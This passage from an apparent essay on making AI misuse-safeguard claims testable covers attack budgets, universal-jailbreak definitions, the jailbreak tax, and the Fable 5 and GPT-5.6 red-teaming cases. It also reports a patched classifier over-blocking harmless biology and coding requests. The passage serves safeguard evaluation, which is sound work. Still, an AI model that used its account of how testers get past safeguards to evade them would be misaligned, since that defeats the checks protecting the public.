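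Herley says that people who make such claims evade or reverse the burden of proof, because a measure's supporters win by default when nobody can show that it is useless. Developers can still bear the burden of showing that their safeguards work, while critics bear it for their own claims. If a critic says that a developer hasn't shown its safeguards work, anyone who can read the developer's evidence can check that claim. But a critic who says the safeguards don't work should produce an attack or say by when one will succeed. A critic who wants a particular measure should say under what conditions it would make a visible difference.

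A developer's claim that its safeguards are sufficient meets Herley's standard for a scientific claim, because a successful attack would show that it is false.

### Unbroken or untried

One attack is enough to refute a false claim of security, but a safeguard that has stood for a year deserves some trust only if capable people tried to break it. Schneier (1998), a cryptographer, wrote in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* that the best people in his field had no time to attack every new cipher. They chose ciphers that came from respected designers, were used in large public systems or appeared in the academic literature. A cipher that an unknown person posted online could stay unbroken because nobody had looked at it.

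Well-known AI models get plenty of attention, but obstacles may still keep critics from testing their safeguards. An outside researcher who sends suspicious requests can lose their account, just as an attacker would. Researchers may also fear being sued or prosecuted, or lack access to a model that the company offers only to vetted customers.

Bans and access limits are part of a system's safeguards, so a developer could argue that if they make a critic give up, they would stop a criminal too. But a criminal is more likely than an honest researcher to ignore the law and open another account under a false name. A year without a reported jailbreak is therefore weak evidence of security until the developer can show who tried and what access they had.

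### Two rules from cryptography

Cryptographers have long had to judge systems that nobody has broken yet, and two of their rules apply to AI safeguards. The older one comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works, so that only the key has to stay secret. One reason is that designs leak, because many people have to know them and an enemy can capture equipment or bribe staff. The other is that an army can change a key quickly but may need years to replace a cipher that all its units use.

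A misuse safeguard usually has no equivalent of a cryptographic key, a small secret that the developer could change while the rest of the design stayed public. Attackers can learn about the design from former employees, or by sending messages and seeing which the system blocks. A developer that follows Kerckhoffs's principle would therefore assume that attackers know how the safeguards work, and would give its testers the same knowledge. The principle doesn't require the developer to publish the details. Secrecy may slow attackers down, but the developer can't know for how long, so its claim that the safeguards prevent misuse shouldn't depend on secrecy.

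The other rule, from Schneier, is that anyone can design a cipher that they cannot break themselves. *Schneier's Law* extends this to security systems in general and notes that Charles Babbage complained about overconfident cipher designers in 1864. A designer protects a system against the attacks they can think of, so it will pass if they test it with the same attacks. Passing is much better evidence of the designer's skill at attacking than of the system's security.

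In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier (1999) describes an amateur who kept bringing a cryptographer new versions of his cipher, each with a fix for the last attack. The cryptographer finally put three envelopes on the table, each containing a different attack on the latest version, and told the amateur to take one and not return until he had discovered the other two. Schneier compares the amateur's approach to that of an engineer whose first three bridges collapsed and whose fourth, which few people would want to drive over, has stood for a month.

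Schneier sees some value in designers' tests of their own work. His team spent more than 1,000 hours analysing their cipher Twofish, and he thought this analysis had some value because everyone on the team had experience breaking other people's ciphers. By the same reasoning, an AI company's failure to break its own safeguards is stronger evidence that they work if its red team has broken other companies' safeguards.

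He also wrote that the only way to prove a cipher's strength was to have the best cryptographers analyse it for years. Even that would not strictly be proof, and AI models are rarely analysed for that long. Timm and colleagues tested models from four companies in the week of 29 June 2026. In their final round two weeks later, they tested newer models from three of the four.

No evidence could establish a developer's claim that nobody will ever get past its safeguards. If the developer also had the burden of persuasion, it would lose however good its safeguards were, and the burden would amount to the ban its opponents fear. To have any chance of meeting the burden, the developer has to make a narrower claim, limited to certain attackers, a certain amount of help and a certain period.

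## What a testable safeguard claim must state

A claim about safeguards is testable if the developer and its critics could agree in advance on a result that would show it to be false. "Our model is robust to misuse" is not testable, because the developer can dismiss any successful attack by saying that the attacker was unusually skilled, had too much time, got answers that wouldn't have helped anyone, or attacked last month's version. To rule out such replies, the developer has to state beforehand who the attacker is, what resources the attacker has, which harm and which system the claim covers, what counts as a successful attack, and how long the claim applies.

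### The attacker and the budget

A safeguard claim must specify the attacker. Otherwise, the developer can dismiss a successful red teamer as a specialist whom no criminal could match, and a critic can dismiss an unsuccessful one as an amateur. Clymer and colleagues specify a novice with less than $30,000, and separately claim that their red teamers are on average more competent than that novice. A reviewer can check the second claim by looking at who the red teamers were.

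The *attack budget* is the time, money, skill, knowledge and access an attacker is assumed to have. A safeguard may hold for an afternoon but not for a year, so testers need a budget to know when they may stop. The company in the earlier invented example assumed an attacker with $30,000 and six months. Its twenty red teamers worked for 1,000 hours in total, which is about what one person working full time has in six months, but each of them had only 50 hours on average. The test was therefore weak evidence about the attacker in the claim, because twenty people with 50 hours each may all get stuck at the same obstacle, which one person with six months would have time to get past.

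A claim that gives the attacker's budget in money must also state what the attacker already has. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, assuming the attacker has FAR.AI's testing tools. For attackers without those tools, FAR.AI offers the figures only as a comparison between models.

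### Grading attacks by points

For decades, makers of smartcards, firewalls and operating systems have had to describe their attackers. Many submit their products for certification under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating computer security. Its evaluators' manual, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), grades each attack by its *attack potential*, roughly the effort and resources it takes. The evaluator gives points for five factors and adds them up.

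The last column of the table gives scores for a hypothetical universal jailbreak of a public chat service. The attacker understands chatbot behavior well and spends three weeks finding the jailbreak, using a laptop and information from the internet.

| Factor | Points in the manual | Invented jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; each further month adds 2 or 3, reaching 17 at half a year; longer 19 | 4 |
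| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 | 4 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 | 0 |
| Total | | 11 |

Under the manual, a total of 0–9 points is Basic, 10–13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14–19 is Moderate, 20–24 is High and anything above that is Beyond High. At 11 points, this jailbreak is Enhanced-Basic. A product would still pass if its maker had claimed resistance to Basic attackers, but would fail if the maker had claimed resistance to Enhanced-Basic attackers. The maker chooses the level in advance, so it can't decide afterwards that a successful attacker was too strong to count. A certificate also covers less than a buyer might assume, since an evaluation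 at the Basic level would not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more, according to FMV, a Swedish agency that certifies products under the scheme.

The scheme fits language models badly in several ways. It measures the window of opportunity by how long the attacker needs access, or how many copies of a device they would use up. The invented attacker needs three weeks of access, which counts as moderate, but the manual gives 0 points if the attacker runs no risk of detection. The verdict therefore depends on one evaluator's opinion of the identity checks. An evaluator who thought a banned user could open another account might choose 0, and the total would fall to 7. The jailbreak would then be rated Basic, and the product would fail at every level.

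A bigger problem is that the manual gives one total for finding an attack and carrying it out, even though others can reuse an attack once it is found. If the finder posts a jailbreak on a forum, the next person needs a few minutes and no expertise, and their attack might score 0. The manual does mention that attackers can get free tools made by others, but a single total cannot describe both the finder and the copier. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, notes that the smartcard version of the scheme scores the two stages separately. Separate scores would suit jailbreaks better, because a developer could then say whether it claims that jailbreaks are hard to find or hard to use once published.

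Under the manual, an attack also either defeats the product's security or does not, but a jailbreak may work on half of all requests, or fail on the first try and work on the second. The basic scoring model leaves out attacks that depend on an unlikely event, although an evaluator may cite that dependence to justify a different rating.

The manual states that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, has published guidance for one type of product, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025). The points would mean little for AI safeguards without a separate adaptation.

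### The design basis threat

Attack potential is a rating of particular attacks, whereas nuclear regulators describe an adversary in advance, called the *design basis threat*, and require each site to be able to defeat it. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version includes well-trained attackers who are willing to die and who have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicles and help from an insider. Details such as the number of attackers are left out of the public text and shared with plant operators in confidence. Mock attackers test the guards at each nuclear power plant at least once every three years. Operators do not have to design their plants to withstand an attack by an enemy state.

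The regulator chooses the adversary, so a plant operator can't pick one it already knows it can beat. A critic who describes a stronger adversary may have a good argument for changing the threat used in the test, as the commission did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but hasn't shown that the operator failed the test. The claim is testable even though the details of the threat are secret, because the people who run the tests know them.

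A design basis threat describes one group attacking one site, but thousands of people can attack a chat service at the same time. If each of 10,000 people has a one in a thousand chance of success, about ten will succeed. Anyone making a safeguard claim must therefore state whether it applies to each attacker individually or to all attackers together.

### The harm, the version and the period

"Misuse" can mean anything from writing an insult to starting an epidemic, and safeguards that prevent one harm may not prevent another. In a study by Timm and colleagues, an experienced red teamer assembled 500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques. None was universal for biological requests to Grok 4.5, but 385 were universal in at least one of the other four domains (chemical weapons, nuclear and radiological weapons, explosives and cyberattacks). A claim that Grok 4.5 resisted these jailbreaks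 would therefore need to state which domain it covers.

A developer that names a narrow harm also has to say why it left out other harms. Clymer and colleagues restrict their main argument to novices who follow one path to harm. They add a separate claim that the model can't cause this class of harm in any other way. Without that claim, a developer could defend the path where its safeguards work best and ignore the other paths.

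A claim must also state the model version. The same 500 combinations included ten that were universal for biological requests to Grok 4.3, the model before Grok 4.5. Any of the ten would refute a claim about Grok 4.3 but not one about Grok 4.5. If the claim named only "Grok", nobody could say whether it had been refuted.

A complete claim includes the model's name and settings, the safeguards in force and the ways users can reach the model. Settings matter because they affect the result. Timm and colleagues report how much reasoning each model did before answering, since more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. They tested the models only through direct messages, not as agents that use tools. A developer that retrains its classifiers every day can't list each version in advance, but it can make the claim about whichever version is running and keep records of which version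 a tester attacked.

A safeguard claim must state the period it covers. Otherwise, the developer can say that the claim was true on the day of the test, while customers assume that it still is. Clymer and colleagues look one month ahead because their hypothetical developer expects to need up to a month to notice and correct a growing risk. They call the month an arbitrary placeholder for the time a real developer would need. The evidence then has to support a forecast for the next month rather than for the life of the model, but the developer has to keep renewing that evidence.

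### When a jailbreak counts as universal

Many developers' claims are about universal jailbreaks, but people define the term differently. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a procedure, either automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns a question into a message to which the model gives the same response as unrestricted access would provide.

Timm and colleagues require success on at least 54 of a domain's 72 test requests (75%). A response succeeds if automated graders find it compliant and relevant enough and it contains at least half of the harmful content on a checklist. The graders don't check whether that content is accurate.

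A tester might find a procedure that gets detailed answers to 60 of the 72 requests, but with mistakes that the unrestricted model wouldn't make. The procedure is universal by Timm and colleagues' definition, because it gets detailed answers to 83% of the requests, but not by Clymer and colleagues' definition, because the answers are worse than those from unrestricted access.

A procedure can also be universal by Clymer and colleagues' definition but not by Timm and colleagues'. Suppose the unrestricted model knows too little to give more than vague answers to 24 of the 72 requests. A procedure that removed every effect of the safeguards would meet the first definition, but it would succeed on only 48 requests, or 67%, which is too few to meet the second.

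Outsiders rarely have an unrestricted copy of a company's model, so they can't easily check whether a jailbroken answer is as good as an unrestricted one. FAR.AI's definition lets them compare companies without that copy. But it doesn't count a jailbreak that works on 50 requests, even if those include the ones that matter most to someone building a weapon. A developer that reports "no universal jailbreaks" without giving its definition could be using either definition or a different one. If it chooses the definition after the test, it can choose one that it passes.

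### Answers that help and answers that don't

The two definitions differ mainly over the quality of the answers, and this matters because a jailbreak can get past a model's safeguards and also make its answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss. Instructions for a bomb are hard to grade, so they trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology. They then used eight types of jailbreak to get answers anyway. They define the *jailbreak tax* as the share of the model's normal accuracy that it loses:

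jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, normally solves about 94% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. One jailbreak reduced its accuracy by 91%, to about 8%, while others barely changed it. Refusals don't affect these results, because the jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered. How often a jailbreak got past the refusals did not predict how good the answers would be.

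In another experiment, Nikolić and colleagues reworded math problems to mention things like bombs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training made it refuse most of them. Some jailbreaks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. A test that counted every answer as a success would have overstated how much these jailbreaks helped.

A developer might therefore hope that attackers who get past its safeguards will receive poor help. Nikolić and colleagues also found about the same loss in a larger Llama model as in smaller ones, which suggested that it might persist as models improved.

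Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found the opposite for models made by Anthropic, where they work. They tried 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red teamers, on five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost only 7.7% when it could reason as long as possible. Weaker models lost more partly because they often couldn't decipher the question once the jailbreak had altered it. The jailbreak that was best at getting past Anthropic's classifiers reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by 2%.

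The two papers tested different models and jailbreaks, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the 2026 results are a better guide to what attackers could get from a leading model. The loss hasn't disappeared everywhere. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning, compared with 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary experiment, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40% on an agentic task. Multiple-choice results may therefore understate the loss in a long project such as building a weapon.

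Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases should not rely on jailbreaks meaningfully reducing the quality of a model's answers. This seems right even if the average loss is large, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak that leaves the answers intact. A developer can still measure the quality of the answers that testers get. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model's answer without safeguards). A scale like this prevents a developer from arguing only after a successful attack that the answers were useless, or a critic from counting nonsense as a breach.

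### A claim that a test could refute

The company in the invented example could replace "our model is robust to misuse" with this:

> From 1 January to 30 June 2027, no person working alone with an undergraduate science education, $30,000, 1,000 hours and a written description of our safeguards will get useful answers to more than 10 of the 40 biological weapons requests on our sealed list. The claim covers whichever version of Model X is running on our public chat service, at any setting users can choose. An answer is useful if specialists who don't know where it came from score it at least 0.8, where 1 means as helpful as the same model's answer without safeguards. We assume the person has not stolen the model.

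The numbers are invented, and a reviewer might object to any of them. The company could have made the claim easy to meet by allowing the attacker only ten minutes, but the reviewer would see that limit and could argue that it is too short. If a tester within the stated limits gets eleven useful answers in March, the claim is false, and the company can't reply that the tester was too skilled or attacked the wrong version.

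## Whether one jailbreak refutes the claim

Real disputes are rarely as clear-cut as a test of the invented company's claim. Somebody gets a model to do one thing it should have refused, critics conclude that the safeguards don't work, and the developer replies that it never promised perfection. Both may be right, because people make three different claims about safeguards, and a single jailbreak affects each differently.

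### Three claims

The *no-jailbreak claim* is that no jailbreak exists. Any jailbreak refutes it, no matter who found it or how long they took. Leading developers don't make this claim. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), even universal jailbreaks probably exist for every model.

The *budget claim* is that no attacker of a given kind will find a universal jailbreak within a given attack budget. A jailbreak refutes this claim only if it is universal and an attacker of that kind found it within the budget. If the claim is about novices with 1,000 hours, a team of specialists that succeeds after 3,000 hours has not refuted it. A specialist team's success may still weaken the claim. For example, if the team needed only ten hours, a reviewer would have reason to doubt that a novice needs more than 1,000.

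The *rate claim* is that attacks succeed less often than some stated rate. It allows for some successes, so one jailbreak changes the estimated rate without necessarily refuting the claim. Suppose testers make 500 attempts and one succeeds. The estimated rate is 0.2%, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 0.005% to 1.1%. If the true rate were at the top of that interval, only 2.5% of such tests would produce so few successes, and if it were at the bottom, only 2.5% would produce any. A developer that had claimed a rate below 5% could keep its claim, and one that had claimed a rate below 0.001% could not. If it had claimed a rate below 1%, the test would not settle whether the claim was true, and the result would depend on who had the burden of persuasion.

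Even a correct estimate misleads if anyone can repeat the attempt that worked. The 0.2% is the testers' success rate while they were searching for a jailbreak. An attacker who learns which attempt worked can skip the other 499. If the jailbreak works 90% of the time when repeated, and 1,000 people copy it from a forum, about 900 of them will get help on the first try.

The rate also depends on which attempts the testers chose to make. They could lower it to 0.02% by adding 4,500 attempts they expected to fail, even if the safeguards had not improved. A developer that reports a rate should therefore report separately whether any of the successes could be repeated.

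### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about what a single jailbreak showed, and the public lost access to a model as a result. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for trusted organisations that defend against cyberattacks. Fable 5 was available to the public and had classifiers that blocked many cybersecurity requests and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

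In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that these safeguards had to withstand "sustained and sophisticated" attempts to bypass them, because attackers could make money from the model's abilities. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* quotes the company's evidence. A bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, and outside red teams had not found one either.

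Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, got past the safeguards within two days. They prompted Fable 5 in a way that made it identify several vulnerabilities, which are software flaws an attacker could use to break in. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon took its concerns to senior officials on Thursday 11 June, according to the Financial Express article *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*.

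Accounts of the next day conflict. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow and not a full jailbreak. Officials were not persuaded. According to The AI Daily Brief, they cited a National Security Agency review of Amazon's findings as "proof".

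At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbade the company to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, and did not explain why this was necessary. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

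Anthropic replied that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. It called Amazon's finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It argued that if governments recalled models over findings like this, they would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

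Over the next two weeks Anthropic checked how much of this other models could do, and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. By Anthropic's figures, the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

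### Which claim they were arguing about

Anthropic was defending a claim about how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak. It had conceded at launch that someone would find jailbreaks, and said in its statement that it aimed to make them either narrow or "very expensive" to find. A universal jailbreak found with little effort would refute this claim, but Amazon's was not universal. However, Anthropic never specified how much effort counted as "very expensive", and the thousands of hours were a record of past testing, not a limit it had announced beforehand. It also expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. If that had happened after 200 hours, or after 20,000, the company and its critics could have argued about whether the claim had failed.

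The government's position is harder to reconstruct, because Lutnick gave no reasons and most of the later accounts come from unnamed officials. The government may have been holding Anthropic to the no-jailbreak claim. If so, Amazon's finding was enough to refute the claim, and Anthropic was right that no company could meet that standard.

Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). Their position makes more sense if they thought safeguards must keep the public from getting dangerous help with even one kind of cyberattack. A narrow jailbreak can refute the claim that safeguards meet this standard, even if nobody has found a universal one.

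Anthropic's comparison with weaker models does answer the objection if the comparison is fair, because help that anyone can get elsewhere gives attackers little uplift. But the comparison covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show what the technique would have produced on other software, where Fable 5's greater ability might have mattered. Anthropic also said that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and this is the claim officials would have wanted someone else to check. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, explains that the line between defensive work on code and an attack is hard to draw because the two involve much of the same work. He still thought the jailbreak was probably not a practical problem, because knowing about a weakness is only one of many steps towards severe harm.

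Officials may also have had reasons unrelated to the strength of the safeguards. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that one official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the warning. According to a press report quoted by the blogger Willison, models that nobody can jailbreak would be one way to end the dispute, but an "attitude fix" might be enough.

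Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* first reported that there was also a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Financial Express adds that the group may have used the jailbreak Amazon found, but that nobody outside the government knows what evidence there was. Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter with it. If the suspicion was correct, the government had a much better reason to act quickly than a demonstration by friendly researchers.

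Neither side had emphasized rates before Fable 5 returned. "Over 99%" is a rate claim about a single technique, and like all such claims, it is weaker when attackers can retry. If 1% of attempts got through at random, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). Anthropic says the model may give some information in the remaining cases, but not enough detail to help a cyberattacker.

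### Grading a jailbreak

Software companies already have a common scale for the severity of vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued after the dispute that jailbreaks need one too, so that developers know which findings to fix first and governments know when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. Evaluators score a jailbreak on four axes:

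- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models. It gets the top score of 4 if the model produces work at the level of an expert, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. If the score is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
- Breadth measures how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
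- Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, can score 0.

The total gives a provisional level, which evaluators can raise but not lower. They can raise it if, for example, the developer has no quick fix or the model has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software.

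If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline for 19 days, scores 0 for capability gain and would be rated CJS-0. If officials were right that it unlocked dangerous capabilities, the other axes count too. Breadth would probably score above 0, since the technique worked on several vulnerabilities. Discoverability would have been low while only Amazon and the government knew the method, and higher after Anthropic outlined it in a public statement on 12 June.

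The scale would not have settled this dispute, because the two sides disagreed about the first score. It might have made the argument more useful, because the officials would have had to name a capability that attackers could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic drafted the scale after the event, and its rule that scoring stops when a jailbreak gives attackers no added capability matches the company's own defence. Outsiders would have more reason to trust a score from someone other than the developer.

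The rule is sensible when applied to one jailbreak. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that found it before then would have helped attackers a great deal, whereas today scanners detect it. But the tools available to attackers include other companies' models. If one of those models will find a certain kind of flaw for anybody, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a better-protected model scores 0, so the least careful developer could set the standard for everyone.

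The scale also depends on what a developer thinks its safeguards should block. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a *safety margin*. It considers a jailbreak minor if it gets answers only to requests inside this margin, and it considers Amazon's finding minor. But Anthropic's July list of what the classifiers should stop includes exploit development, with no exception for exploits that weaker models could also write. Amazon's researchers obtained a demonstration of one such exploit. By that list, the safeguards failed to block something they should have, even if the failure gave attackers nothing new.

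What counts as a failure can also change. In its documentation for Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic says the new model will allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Part of what had been a jailbreak in June was therefore permitted three months later, so repeating that part of Amazon's test on Fable 5.1 would not refute the claim.

A developer could use severity levels to state a better budget claim, such as "no attacker with 1,000 hours will find a jailbreak rated CJS-3 or above". That claim would cover a narrow jailbreak with grave consequences, which a claim about universal jailbreaks leaves out.

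### GPT-5.6

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public on 9 July, eight days after Fable 5 returned. The UK AI Security Institute had tested their safeguards in several rounds, and its results look much worse than Amazon's. OpenAI confirms in the system card that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round. Some of them got the model to complete long tasks, such as developing exploits. The institute often needed only hours to develop one, and the jailbreaks did not seem to lower the model's scores on public tests of hacking ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

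The institute had also broken the previous model, GPT-5.5, with a universal jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had provided, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

OpenAI also defines its goal by how much effort an attack takes. It wants attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to find a universal jailbreak, but gives no figure. Like Anthropic, it worries less about jailbreaks that work on a single task, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model.

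Four private organisations attacked OpenAI's safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch. OpenAI also used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically, and tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10% of the tasks, and after further work, on 0%. The 0% is good evidence that OpenAI stopped this attack, but it doesn't show how often a different universal jailbreak would succeed.

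A jailbreak found "within hours" does not necessarily refute a claim of "considerable time and effort", because the institute had advantages that no ordinary attacker has. Its testers could read the monitoring model's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and they saw immediately how the classifiers labelled each message. OpenAI would have to show how much time this saved. If a jailbreak took the institute five hours and would take an outsider a hundred times as long, the outsider would need 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, which a criminal group could manage.

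### What would justify the different outcomes

Both companies treat universal jailbreaks as the most serious failure. Testers reported none for Fable 5, yet its users lost access for 19 days. GPT-5.6 went on sale even though testers found universal jailbreaks in every round. Someone could defend both decisions by pointing to four differences between the cases.

When officials acted on 12 June, Fable 5 was available to the public and Amazon's technique still worked on it. OpenAI had worked on the jailbreaks reported to it before GPT-5.6's general release. This difference is a good reason to treat Fable 5 as more urgent and, if the jailbreak was dangerous, would justify suspending it until Anthropic had a fix. It does little to support confidence in GPT-5.6, because the institute expected more jailbreaks of the same sort.

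The underlying models may also differ in how much damage they could do. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 could not complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. A more dangerous model needs stronger evidence, but the abilities each jailbreak released matter more here. Anthropic says Amazon's technique released abilities that weaker models already had. The institute's jailbreaks seemed to leave GPT-5.6's hacking abilities intact, and in a separate test the strongest of the three models completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts.

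OpenAI had also cooperated with the government, which officials may have valued. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company began with a limited release to trusted partners on 26 June, at the government's request. A government can reasonably prefer a company that accepts such requests, since it depends on the company to report and fix later jailbreaks. But the company's cooperation would not help a reviewer decide whether its safeguards work.

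If a hostile group was using Fable 5's jailbreak, that would justify the order to suspend Fable 5 better than the test results do, but the public has no evidence either way. On the test results alone, the case for restricting GPT-5.6 was at least as strong as the case for suspending Fable 5.

### Whether a patch restores the claim

Both companies responded to jailbreaks by blocking them. Blocking a jailbreak can't restore the claim that none exist, because there is no reason to think the one found was the only one.

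A jailbreak that refutes a budget claim about the old version does not refute the same claim about the patched version. But most of the evidence for the claim also came from the old version, and the patch may have changed how the safeguards respond to other attacks. The developer can say that the claim has support only after new testers have spent the stated budget on the patched version.

If the claim is about the rate of successful jailbreaks, testers need fresh attempts to estimate the new rate after a patch, preferably by people who know about the patch and are trying to get around it. If the developer reruns the same 500 attempts and none succeeds, that shows only that the patch works as designed, because the developer had seen all 500 and built the patch around the one that worked.

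A patch's effectiveness also depends on its breadth. Programmers can often fix a software vulnerability by correcting the faulty code, and Anthropic observes that software flaws are generally easier to find and fix than jailbreaks. It dealt with Amazon's technique by training a classifier to recognise the behaviour, but such a classifier may miss variations that were not in its training data. A broader classifier catches more variations but also blocks more legitimate requests. After Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted more of their coding tasks.

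Whether a new jailbreak suggests that more remain depends on what people believed before. It should shock anyone who accepted the claim that no jailbreaks existed. Anthropic and OpenAI already expected jailbreaks, so they learn little from the existence of another. They can learn more from how long it took to find and whether different testers keep finding the same jailbreaks.

Suppose two teams test the same version separately. One finds ten jailbreaks and the other finds eight, with four on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, which suggests it finds about 40% of all jailbreaks. Its eight would then be 40% of a total of 20. The teams know of 14 between them, so about six remain. If the lists had only one jailbreak in common, the same reasoning would give a total of 80, with 63 still unknown. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way. The estimate is too low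 if some jailbreaks are much easier to find than others, because both teams will find the easy ones. The teams must also agree on when two prompts count as the same jailbreak.

The time testers need to find each new jailbreak is simpler to measure. If the same testers need five hours to break the first version, 50 to break the next and 500 to break the one after that, the patches are making attacks harder. If they need five hours every time, the developer is removing individual jailbreaks without making the next one harder to find. The developer might argue that it patches quickly enough for this not to matter, but it would need separate evidence for that.

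OpenAI did not publish how long each of the institute's rounds took, so readers cannot tell whether the universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 were getting harder to find. The institute expected similar jailbreaks, which suggests that OpenAI's fixes had not restored a budget claim, at least for attackers who have the institute's access.

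## Why failure probabilities fit attackers badly

Engineers in most industries make claims about failure rates. An aircraft designer, for example, claims that the flight controls will fail less often than a stated number of times per hour of flight. If AI developers could do the same for safeguards, reviewers could compare the claimed rate with a limit. But the usual methods for estimating failure rates assume that nobody is trying to cause the failures.

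### Targets in safety engineering

The right measure of failure depends on what a system does. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) suggests a rate of failures over time for a system that controls something dangerous all the time. For a system that acts only in an emergency, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor, it suggests the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the system fails when it has to act. A misuse safeguard is more like the shutdown system, because it has nothing to stop until someone makes a harmful request. Its probability of failure on demand is the chance that this person gets harmful help.

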